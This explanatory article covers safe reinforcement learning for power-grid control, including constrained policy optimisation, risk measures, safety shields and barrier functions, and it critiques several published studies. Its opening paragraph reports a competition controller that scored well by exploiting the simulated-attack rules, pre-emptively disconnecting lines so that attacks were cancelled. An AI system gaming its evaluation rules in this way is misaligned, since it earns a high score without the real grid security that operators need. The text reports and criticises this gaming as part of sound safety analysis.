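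Controllers can also exploit the rules that govern simulated attacks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues built their controller for a 2026 competition, L2RPN AI4RealNet, in which an opponent attacked lines in each region of a 118-node grid. The rules cancelled an attack if any of the region's attackable lines was already out of service, so the controller disconnected one such line in each region when the forecast loading was low enough. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, partly by preventing attacks. On a real grid, disconnecting one line does not stop another from failing, and it leaves fewer paths for the power if another does fail.

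A better test would pause the simulation at regular intervals, apply each loss on the contingency list to a copy of the grid, and report how often the copy stayed within its limits. At the laptop speed, each check takes 0.15 seconds on the 118-substation grid. This test would have exposed any security lost by opening lines, and would show whether a controller with a high survival rate was just lucky.

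### Failures that both tests can miss

Even a grid that passes every N-1 check can black out when several components fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two lines fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both lines fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if a severe storm comes on one day in 500 and has a 5% chance of bringing down both lines, storms alone cause a double failure once in 10,000 days, which is 100 times as often. Checking every pair of lines on the 118-substation grid would take 17,205 simulations per action, or about 14 seconds on the laptop. Operators usually add only the most plausible combinations to the list of failures they check, such as two lines on the same pylons.

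The full N-1 requirement also includes voltage limits, so a controller trained and screened only on line loading can pass its checks and still push voltages out of range. A DC check would have given no warning of the overvoltage in Spain. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) extends the fast distribution factors to include voltage effects, which would reduce the computation needed to screen for voltage violations.

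Most N-1 checks also assume that the grid settles into a new steady state after the loss. In the first seconds, generators may instead fall out of step with each other, or power swings may grow until protection equipment disconnects more plants. Detecting either problem requires a dynamic simulation of those seconds. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut consider this too slow to run for every candidate, so ToOp leaves dynamic stability and short-circuit currents for operators to check.

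## How does constrained policy optimization limit dangerous behaviour?

Whichever failures designers train a controller to avoid, they must decide how much each one should count. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r_t - \lambda c_t$$

Here *c_t* is a cost, such as the megawatt-hours (MWh) of supply lost in that step, and λ is a fixed weight. The difficulty lies in choosing λ. Suppose training could produce any of three policies:

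| Policy | Reward per episode | Lost supply per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 5 MWh |
| Moderate | 90 | 1 MWh |
| Cautious | 60 | 0 MWh |

The risky policy scores best if λ is below 2.5, the moderate one if λ is between 2.5 and 30, and the cautious one if λ is above 30. Designers do not know these thresholds before training, and they change whenever somebody edits the reward or moves the controller to another grid.

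The range of useful penalty weights can also be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated massive penalties, while with a weight of 5, it avoided them but never learned to earn any reward. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same dilemma for grids, where a controller may ignore a low penalty but may become so cautious under a high one that it stops exploring.

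### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the cost separate from the reward and puts a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \dots + \gamma^T c_T\,\big] \le d$$

*J* is the expected return, as before, and *J_C* is the expected total cost, calculated the same way. The limit *d* is in units that operators understand. If they set it at 1 MWh, the solution in the example is the moderate policy, no matter how the designers scale the reward. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

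If later losses are discounted, a controller could meet the limit by postponing a power cut until it counts for little. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) also considers limits on the average cost per step, which weight early and late losses equally. The examples below leave out discounting to avoid this problem.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to let the training program adjust λ. It looks for

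$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its reward and cost.
2. Improve the policy, for example with PPO, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost was above the limit, and lower it if the cost was below.

The update in step 3 is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

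where α is the step size. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.5, and each round finds the best of the three policies for the current λ. The risky policy exceeds the 1 MWh limit by 4 MWh, so λ rises to 2 and then to 4. At that weight the moderate policy is best. It loses exactly 1 MWh, so λ stops changing. The program has found a workable weight by itself, but for two rounds the controller lost five times the permitted amount.

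With a limit of 2 MWh, λ would never settle. It would fall while the moderate policy was in use, until the risky policy became best again, and then jump back up. The loss would average 2 MWh over many rounds, but it would be 5 MWh in about a quarter of them. Su and colleagues list this kind of oscillation among the method's drawbacks.

The Lagrangian method therefore does not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit during training. Only the final policy should meet the limit, and only if training converges. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* as a remedy that comes after the violation.

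Starting with a high λ is not a reliable fix. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 for a simple simulated robot, the robot stayed within its limit but could lose much of its reward. They add that λ may fall during a calm period and then rise too slowly when the policy changes. Their four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, about 350 rounds into training, when its constraint cost rose sharply. A grid controller that suddenly learned to split several substations in a row could cause a similar jump.

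### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues' own method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), predicts the cost of each update before making it:

1. Run the current policy π_k. For each action, estimate the advantage *A* in reward and a matching advantage *A_C* in cost, which is how much more cost follows than on average from that state.
2. Find the nearby policy that promises the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
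3. Check the result against the recorded data, and shorten the update if it fails.
4. If no nearby policy meets the limit, ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost fastest. This is the recovery step.

Step 2 solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

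The averages use states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would take in them. *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within distance δ of the old policy form the trust region. CPO chooses the new policy from this region because the old policy's data provide little information about a controller that would take the grid into very different states.

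If the present policy loses 0.8 MWh per episode and the limit is 1 MWh, an update may add at most 0.2 MWh of predicted loss. If the present policy already loses 3 MWh and no policy in the trust region gets below 1 MWh, the recovery step changes the network's weights θ to

$$\theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top} H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

where *b* is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and the matrix *H* describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as the weights move. The square root makes the step just long enough to reach the edge of the trust region.

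CPO computes a new λ for every update, so a poor starting value does no lasting harm. On the simulated robots it brought the cost to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. But CPO is harder to program, and Liu and colleagues note that it is difficult to use with several constraints, which a grid would certainly need.

Its guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts it, CPO bounds the worst-case violation at each update, which is different from preventing one. The bound is

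$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. If ε_C is only 0.1 MWh, the theorem allows a policy with a 1 MWh limit to lose 141 MWh. Su and colleagues place CPO in a family of methods that they credit with guaranteeing hard limits, which is more than this bound supports.

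To get a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost function a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This addition almost completely made up for the method's approximation errors. For a grid, designers could increase the cost when an overload becomes likely within the next hour, before any line exceeds its limit.

### Interior-point policy optimization

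Liu and colleagues' method, interior-point policy optimization (IPO), makes the cost more expensive as it approaches the limit. It adds a logarithm to PPO's usual objective *L*:

$$\max_{\theta}\ L(\theta) + \frac{1}{t}\,\log\big(d - J_C(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches *d*, so it acts as a barrier. Its effect on each update is the same as that of a penalty with the weight

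$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t\,(d - J_C)}$$

With a limit of 1 MWh and *t* = 20, this weight is 0.1 when the policy loses 0.5 MWh, 0.5 when it loses 0.9 MWh, and 5 when it loses 0.99 MWh. The Lagrangian method raises λ only after the lost energy exceeds the limit.

The constant *t* determines how close the policy can get to the limit before the barrier penalizes it heavily. Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier lowers the achievable objective by at most *m*/*t*, where *m* is the number of constraints, so a large *t* sacrifices little reward. But *CSPO* (2026) points out that a large *t* also makes the barrier steeper near the limit, so a small error in the estimated cost there can change the policy greatly.

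In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot collected apples and was allowed to hit an average of one bomb per episode. An untrained policy hit about 0.8. After training with CPO it hit about 1, and after training with IPO about 0.25, with almost the same reward. CPO training therefore raised the hit rate to the limit, although a similar reward was possible with fewer hits. If a designer wants a controller to keep a margin below the limit, a barrier method such as IPO seems the better choice, though this comparison comes from the paper that introduced IPO and does not involve a grid.

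The logarithmic barrier is defined only when the cost is below the limit, so training has to start with a policy that already complies. On a stressed grid, a policy of doing nothing would not comply. The method also cannot handle a limit of zero, because no policy can have a negative cost.

| Method | What it guarantees during training | What it guarantees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Nothing | Nothing, unless the weight happens to be right |
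| Lagrangian | Nothing, and costs may swing widely | Average cost within the limit, if training converges |
| CPO | A loose bound on each violation | The same loose bound |
| IPO | Average cost within the limit, if the first policy complies and the cost estimates are accurate | The same, with a bounded loss of reward |

The entries in the last column apply to average costs in situations like those the simulator produced. For a grid controller, they matter more than those in the middle column, because a violation in a simulator harms nobody. Guarantees during training would become important if the controller kept learning after operators put it into service.

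### Turning grid limits into costs

Designers have to express each grid limit as a number that the simulator can add up:

| What to limit | Possible cost at each step | What the cost misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overloads | Number of lines above their limit or disconnected by an overload | A line at 101% counts as much as one at 190% |
| Voltage violations | How far each busbar's voltage lies outside 95% to 105% of nominal, added up | Many slight deviations can equal one dangerous one |
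| Load shedding | MWh of demand not supplied | Whether the customers include a hospital |
| Irreversible actions | Hours that operators would need to undo the action, beyond the first hour | Damage that results from doing nothing |

Marchesini and colleagues use the overload cost in RL2Grid. The voltage cost comes from a study that Su and colleagues describe.

Nobody appears to have tried the approach in the last row on a power grid. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which several controllers share a grid, names the irreversible consequences of switching as one reason training fails on larger grids. Early random actions often lead to states from which the controllers cannot recover. But neither this benchmark nor RL2Grid limits actions that lead to such states.

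A budget for hard-to-reverse actions might allow the controller 10 points per week. Busbar switching would use no points, because operators can undo it within the hour. Stopping a thermal unit that takes eight hours to restart would use 7, so the controller could stop one such unit in a typical week but not two. The budget should not discount later actions, or those late in the week would count for almost nothing. It should also count events, such as a line tripping after an overload, or the controller could stay within the limit by letting equipment fail.

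Even then, the limit would apply to the average week. A controller that stopped no units for nine weeks and used 100 points in the tenth would comply.

### How an average limit can permit a disaster

Suppose a CMDP limits lost supply to an average of 1 MWh per episode. One policy loses 1 MWh every time. Another loses nothing in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 1,000 MWh in the remaining one. Both average 1 MWh, so both satisfy the limit, and training will favour the second if it earns slightly more reward.

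Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them. It is the mean loss over the worst episodes, for example the worst 1%. For the steady policy, this is still 1 MWh. For the other, the worst ten episodes in 1,000 include one loss of 1,000 MWh and nine of zero, so the mean is 100 MWh. A common formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z) = \min_{\nu}\ \Big\{\,\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - \nu,\, 0)\big]\Big\}$$

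where *Z* is the loss in an episode and α is now the share of episodes that counts as the worst, here 0.01. The best value of ν is the loss at which the worst 1% begins. For the second policy that is zero, which gives 0 + 100 × 1 = 100 MWh. *TRC* (2023) builds a limit on CVaR into a trust-region method similar to CPO.

Two other kinds of limit are possible. A probabilistic constraint requires the loss to stay below some amount in, say, 99% of episodes. A state-wise constraint, which Su and colleagues call instantaneous, has to hold at every step. The table applies each kind to the two policies:

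| Limit | 1 MWh every episode | 1,000 MWh once in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss at most 1 MWh | Complies | Complies |
| Loss at most 1 MWh in 99% of episodes | Complies | Complies |
| CVaR over the worst 1% at most 5 MWh | Complies | Breaks the limit |
| Never more than 1 MWh lost in one step | Complies | Breaks the limit if the loss comes within a day |

The probabilistic constraint fails to catch the disaster because it ignores the size of the losses in the remaining 1%.

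CVaR is useful because it focuses on the rare worst outcomes, but this also makes it hard to estimate. Suppose a policy's only losses come from a disaster that occurs once in 1,000 episodes. A batch of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the policy's measured CVaR is zero. Even a batch of 1,000 would miss the disaster 37% of the time. Designers can make rare failures more common in the simulator and give each one less weight in the average. For example, they could simulate a failure 100 times as often as it really occurs and count each occurrence as a hundredth. This only works for failures they have thought of in advance.

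State-wise constraints, which must hold at every instant, are closest to what operators want. Su and colleagues write that most power-system limits are of this kind and that researchers commonly treat them that way, though some studies use cumulative limits as a simpler substitute. Designers can turn a cumulative constraint into a state-wise one by capping the average number of violations at zero, since the average can be zero only if violations never happen.

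RL2Grid sets a cost limit of zero for load shedding and islanding. But a zero limit works poorly with the Lagrangian method. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the penalty weight λ rises after every batch that contains a failure and never falls. On a grid where some failures are unavoidable, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward.

### What happened when researchers tried it on grids

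RL2Grid has two constrained versions of each topology task. One sets a limit of zero on load shedding and islanding, and the other limits total overloads per episode. Marchesini and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO on the 14-substation grid, where ordinary PPO had kept the power on for 74% of the month. The constrained controllers never learned to run the grid effectively, still frequently exceeded their limits, and had worse overloads than the unconstrained ones. The researchers suspect that the constraints made it harder to learn anything useful.

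The multi-agent benchmark gives figures. Three controllers each ran part of the same small grid and shared the costs, so that none could push an overload onto its neighbour for free. The researchers also trained a single controller that could see the whole grid. These are the average shares of the episode survived on two years of test data:

| Controller | No constraint | Zero limit on load shedding and islanding | Limit on overloads |
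|---|---|---|---|
| Three cooperating controllers | 79% | 19% | 4% |
| Single controller | 38% | 4% | 1% |

A controller that did nothing survived 18% of the month, and only one of the four constrained versions matched it. In that version, the cooperating controllers with the zero limit tended to settle on a single switching action that increased spare line capacity. They therefore acted rarely, as a conservative controller would, but the grid still blacked out about a fifth of the way through the month.

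The constrained controllers were better at meeting their cost limits than at keeping the grid running, perhaps partly because the benchmark's cost adds up overloads only until the episode ends. A controller that blacks out the grid after seven hours, about 1% of a month, has little time to overload any lines and can stay under a monthly limit. Designers could remove this advantage by counting a blackout as if every line were overloaded for the rest of the month.

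These tests may also be unusually hard for constrained training, because the unconstrained algorithms struggle with topology too. The idle rule, which had helped every controller in RL2Grid, cut survival to about 20% here. Marchesini and colleagues think it left the cooperating controllers too few chances to practise coordinated switching. On the grid of 118 substations, two of the three unconstrained algorithms learned better with redispatch and curtailment, surviving 58% and 67% of the episode, compared with 25% for the third and 29% for doing nothing. Redispatch would be a fairer test of constraints, but the researchers did not report one.

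Zhang and colleagues report more encouraging results from a controller that combines a safety cost with advice from a language model. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that rewards some randomness to encourage exploration, and made two additions:

- A safety critic, which is a second neural network that estimates future overloads and voltage violations. The policy pays a penalty if the estimate exceeds a threshold.
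- A language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which reviews some of the controller's low-reward actions every 200 training steps and proposes better ones. The simulator tries each proposal, and the controller then learns from the result as well as from its original action.

The language model works only during training, which it lengthens from about 5 hours to 35. The table includes an earlier design, ACE, in which a language model suggests actions without being given safety information:

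| Grid | Controller | Reward | Steps survived | Steps with an overload | Steps with a voltage violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 substations | SAC | 16,430 | 518 | 2.49% | 7.07% |
| | ACE | 19,140 | 619 | 1.38% | 2.46% |
| | ACE with safety critic | 21,620 | 684 | 1.50% | 3.67% |
| | Full method | 30,880 | 1,028 | 0.82% | 1.44% |
| 118 substations | SAC | 110,180 | 92 | 1.03% | 4.34% |
| | ACE | 224,280 | 190 | 0.85% | 6.79% |
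| | ACE with safety critic | 316,840 | 271 | 0.49% | 3.11% |
| | Full method | 428,980 | 357 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

The full method had fewer violations and more reward than unconstrained SAC on both grids. Comparing ACE with and without the safety critic shows the effect of the safety cost. Adding the critic reduced both kinds of violation on the larger grid but increased both on the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic may have been too sensitive on the smaller grid and penalised some harmless actions.

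The safety critic's estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and the published threshold for the penalty is 1, so the penalty as written can never apply. Either the program differs from the description, or the critic helped only through the part of the network it shares with the rest of the controller. The tests on the 36-substation grid covered only ten episodes, and the reported survival of 1,028 steps exceeds the stated episode length of 864 steps. On the larger grid, the best controller lasted about 30 hours.

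On the smaller grid, a controller trained with hand-written physical rules in place of the language model had overloads in only 0.45% of steps, the lowest rate of any controller tested, but it kept the grid running for only 514 steps. A low violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the grid stayed up.

The study behind the voltage cost in the earlier table also applied the Lagrangian method, in this case to voltage control. Su and colleagues class the study's limit as soft because the method can encourage safe voltages but cannot ensure them. They contrast it with a controller for local distribution networks that reached a safety rate of 100%. That controller uses a projection instead of an average cost, which restricts it to actions that satisfy the network's physical limits.

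## What can a safety shield guarantee?

Constrained training limits the average harm a controller does, but the policy still chooses every action. A shield is a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. Because it checks every action, it could stop even a mistake the policy makes once in 10,000 steps. Whether it does depends on how it identifies unsafe actions and what it does when no safe action is left.

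### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

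Preemptive shields are easy to combine with PPO, which has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-posed shields also work with an already trained controller, because they leave the policy unchanged.

Replacing actions during training can teach the policy to prefer the wrong ones. Suppose the policy chooses to open a line, but the shield splits a substation instead and the overload disappears. If the training program credits the reward to opening the line, the policy learns to do that more often. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) recommends crediting the action that was carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the rejected choice, but this does not ensure that the final policy avoids it. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, and the policy may depend on it, as other controllers came to depend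 on automatic reversion.

### Looking ahead with a formal model

Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the system. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds.

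The computed shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an opened valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. A check covering only the first second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, since the tank would then hold at most 99, but the tank could overflow during the next two seconds.

The program finds such limits by working backwards:

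1. Mark every state that breaks the safety rule as dangerous.
2. Add every state from which the environment can force the system into a dangerous state, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat until there are no more states to add.

The states left over form the winning region *W*. The shield then permits these actions:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : s' \in W \text{ for every next state } s' \text{ that the model allows}\,\}$$

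Every state in *W* has at least one permitted action, so a system that starts there can stay there forever. This guarantee is absolute, but it covers only systems that behave as the model allows.

Such a guarantee is difficult for a transmission grid for two reasons. First, the grid has too many possible states. Koenighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, whereas the 186 lines of the 118-substation test grid can be on or off in about 10⁵⁶ combinations. Designers would need a much coarser model that still captured every route to an overload. Second, the guarantee must hold in the worst case the model allows. If the environment may disconnect any number of lines at any time, no state is safe and the winning region is empty. Designers would have to limit the environment, for example to one outage at a time.

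A probabilistic shield tolerates a small risk instead. It calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps:

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

Here *x* is always 1 in an unsafe state, and *x*₀ is 0 in all others. The shield permits an action if its sum is at most a chosen threshold ε. Koenighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that the wind could blow into buildings. With ε at 3% or 5% over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with ε at zero.

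The threshold applies to each step separately, so a controller that acts often can accumulate a large total risk even when every action stays below ε.

### Moving an action into the safe range

Redispatch, curtailment and storage orders can take any value within a range, so a shield can adjust an unsafe order instead of rejecting it. Projection replaces the order with the nearest safe one. If the policy orders a generator to increase its output by 50 MW and the largest safe increase is 40 MW, the shield changes the increase to 40 MW.

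Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, developed a faster alternative for frequency control. They assume that the state *x* changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + E d_t$$

where *u* is the control action and *d* a disturbance that stays within a known set *D*. Before training, they compute a set of states *S* in which a simple linear controller can keep the system despite any disturbance in *D*. The safe actions are those that keep the next state in *S*:

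$$\Omega(x_t) = \{\,u \in U : x_{t+1} \in S \text{ for every } d \in D\,\}$$

where *U* contains the actions that the equipment can carry out.

Projection normally requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. Tabas and Zhang avoid this with a formula that rescales the neural network's output to fit Ω. Suppose the safe changes in a battery's output run from −20 to +60 MW, and the linear controller would choose +10. The network produces a number between −1 and 1. The formula converts 0 to +10 MW, 0.5 to +35 (halfway from 10 to 60), and −0.5 to −5 (halfway from 10 to −20). Every number the network can produce therefore maps to a safe action, even before training begins.

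The test used a nine-bus grid with three generators and a limit of 0.1 radians on rotor angle deviations. The method's controller never broke this limit and cost less to run than the linear controller. A controller trained with a penalty for violations broke the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, then broke it again in testing.

The guarantee depends on the matrices *A*, *B* and *E*, which describe one particular network. Opening a line changes them, which would mean recomputing *S* for each topology the controller might use. Tabas and Zhang leave topology changes to future work. Projection also helps little with switching itself, because a breaker has no intermediate position between open and closed.

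### Barrier functions

A barrier function *h*(*x*) measures the remaining safety margin and is negative when the system is unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \eta)\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

The controller may use up at most a share η of the remaining margin in one step. Suppose the margin *h* is 1 minus the highest line loading, and η = 0.25. At a loading of 0.80 the margin is 0.20, so the next loading may be at most 0.85, and the one after that at most 0.8875. The loading can approach 1 but never pass it. With η = 1 the condition becomes an ordinary one-step check, which would allow a jump straight from 0.80 to 1. A lower η makes the controller more conservative.

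For a controller that acts continuously, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes the filter as

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where *u*_nom is the action the policy proposed. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which the margin changes under action *u*, and α sets how fast it may shrink. The filter makes the smallest change to the action that satisfies the constraint.

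Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how safety limits can conflict with what the equipment can do. In the example above, suppose demand is rising quickly and generators at their full ramp rate can only hold the next loading to 0.87. The condition requires at most 0.85, so the filter has no acceptable action to choose.

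Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, apply barrier functions to frequency and voltage. Their voltage barrier is

$$h(v) = (v - v_{\min})(v_{\max} - v)$$

which is positive only between the two limits. A filter adjusts the existing controller's commands in real time. Before use, a separate calculation encloses all the states that the filtered system could reach under a given range of disturbances and checks that none is unsafe. They demonstrated this on a two-area grid and a 39-bus grid. It is a much stronger test than simulating a few scenarios, but their analysis covers only smooth behaviour between switching events. A topology controller's own actions are switching events, so the guarantee would not carry over to it.

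### A barrier in the reward is not a shield

Another study on the 39-bus grid uses a barrier function without any filter. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, trained a controller to shed load after short circuits. It could cut up to 20% of the load at each of three buses at every step. After a short circuit ends, voltages should return to 80% of nominal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. The training program subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the reward:

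$$B = \sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i - V_{\min})^2}$$

*V_i* is the voltage at bus *i*, as a fraction of nominal, and *V*_min is the limit at that moment. The penalty grows without bound as a voltage approaches the limit.

The controller trained on nine scenarios. In one, a 0.15-second short circuit, an ordinary RL controller left three of the four monitored buses with voltage below 90% after half a second. The controller with the barrier met the standard at all four. It also did better than the ordinary one after a short circuit at a bus where none had occurred in training. In a shorter paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (2021), the same team found that a Lagrangian version met the standard too.

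The barrier term in Vu and colleagues' reward does not guarantee that voltages stay above the limit. They argue that voltages will almost surely never cross it because training keeps the reward from falling to minus infinity, but the penalty is infinite only exactly at the limit. Simulated voltages change in jumps, so they can pass the limit without landing on it. With a limit of 95%, a voltage of 90% has the same penalty as one of 100%, which is 400, and a voltage of 50% has a penalty of only about 5. The rest of the reward does penalise low voltage, which probably explains much of the good result. Su and colleagues class barrier terms with methods that encourage safety, and credit only projection, shielding and a few related methods with enforcing hard limits.

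### A simulation shield in Grid2Op

For switching actions, the practical choice has been to simulate each one before using it, as most L2RPN entrants did. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, turns this into a shield. It simulates the proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if

$$\max_{\ell}\ \rho_\ell\big(f(s_t, a_t)\big) > \rho_{\max}$$

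Malik trained controllers with PPO on a 14-substation grid and tested them with and without the shield. In a two-level version, a high-level policy proposes topology changes and a separate layer checks and carries them out. The larger grid was new to the controllers. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps:

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
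| Normal conditions | Unshielded | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | Shielded | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| | Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Forced line outage | Unshielded | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Shielded | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-level, shielded | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Unshielded | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level, unshielded | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
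| | Two-level, shielded | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield clearly helped after line outages, when the shielded controller survived three times as long as the unshielded one. In normal conditions it survived about two hours longer in simulated time. On the larger grid every controller survived to the end, so that test cannot show whether the shield or the two-level design affected survival.

The results contradict Malik's description of safety under the shield as "independent of policy quality". In normal conditions, a controller taking random actions that passed the shield lasted about half of the 200 steps, but it would have survived all of them if policy quality didn't matter. After outages, the shielded controller's peak loading averaged 1.14, well above any limit the shield could have been enforcing.

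The tests are also short and few. Two hundred steps cover less than 17 hours, and the results average 20 or 30 episodes in the small-grid tests and five by default elsewhere. Malik does not report results for a controller that does nothing. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests on a 14-substation grid, such a controller survived about 1,700 steps on average, so the two-level controller may have done well mainly by acting rarely.

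Several descriptions in the paper conflict:

- The loading limit is 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another.
- After a veto, the shield either looks for the safe action closest to the proposal or does nothing.
- The larger grid has 59 lines in one description and 118 buses in another. The L2RPN grid with 59 lines has 36 substations.
- The main text lists redispatch and line reconnection among the actions, but the appendix lists only doing nothing and disconnecting a line.

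The last discrepancy matters most for reversibility. If the appendix is right, the controller could open lines but never close them again, and the shield would have allowed it to open a line as long as the next five minutes looked safe.

### A learned screen is faster but softer

The Gibbs-prior method mentioned earlier replaces the simulation with a neural network's prediction of the highest loading five minutes after each action. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, keep the *K* actions with the lowest predictions and adjust the policy's score for each:

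$$\text{new score}(a) = \text{policy score}(a) - \frac{\beta}{\tau}\,\widehat{\rho}(a)$$

Here ρ̂ is the predicted loading, and β and τ set how strongly the prediction counts. The controller then picks an action at random, and is more likely to pick one with a higher score.

On five test weeks per grid, where a full week is about 2,017 steps, the results were:

| Grid | Actions kept | Steps survived: PPO | Gibbs prior | Strongest comparison | Time per step: Gibbs prior | Strongest comparison |
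|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 64 of 209 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 (greedy search) | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 512 of 66,978 | 1,391 | 1,774 | – (greedy search) | 0.9 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 substations | 512 of 73,357 | 113 | 435 | 718 (LJN, topology only) | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the 36-substation grid, the method earned about 95% of the greedy search's reward in a two-hundredth of the time.

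The shield makes dangerous actions less likely but does not forbid them. Suppose two actions have equal policy scores and predicted loadings of 0.9 and 1.1. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, the controller still picks the overloading action 12% of the time. The shortlist has no safety limit either, so if every action would cause an overload, it contains the ones the network predicts will overload the grid least.

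Selecting the actions with the lowest predicted loading also tends to select those whose loading the network has underestimated. If it badly underestimated the loading for one action in 1,000, there would be about 67 such actions on the 36-substation grid, and many could make the shortlist because their predicted loading would be so low. Simulating all 512 shortlisted actions would catch these errors and would take about 0.4 seconds at the laptop speed given earlier for the 118-substation grid. The network is therefore more useful for finding candidates than for approving them.

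### When the guarantee fails

Even an exact one-step check guarantees only that the next state is within limits, and only if the simulator is right. An action that leads to danger later can still pass, as in the water tank example. Malik acknowledges this and cites overloads that spread with a delay as a reason to look further ahead.

There may also be no safe action. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot be computed in this case, and that the practical answer is to relax the requirement or define a fallback, such as braking a car or landing a drone. A grid cannot stop in the same way, because it has to keep supplying power while the controller or an operator looks for a remedy.

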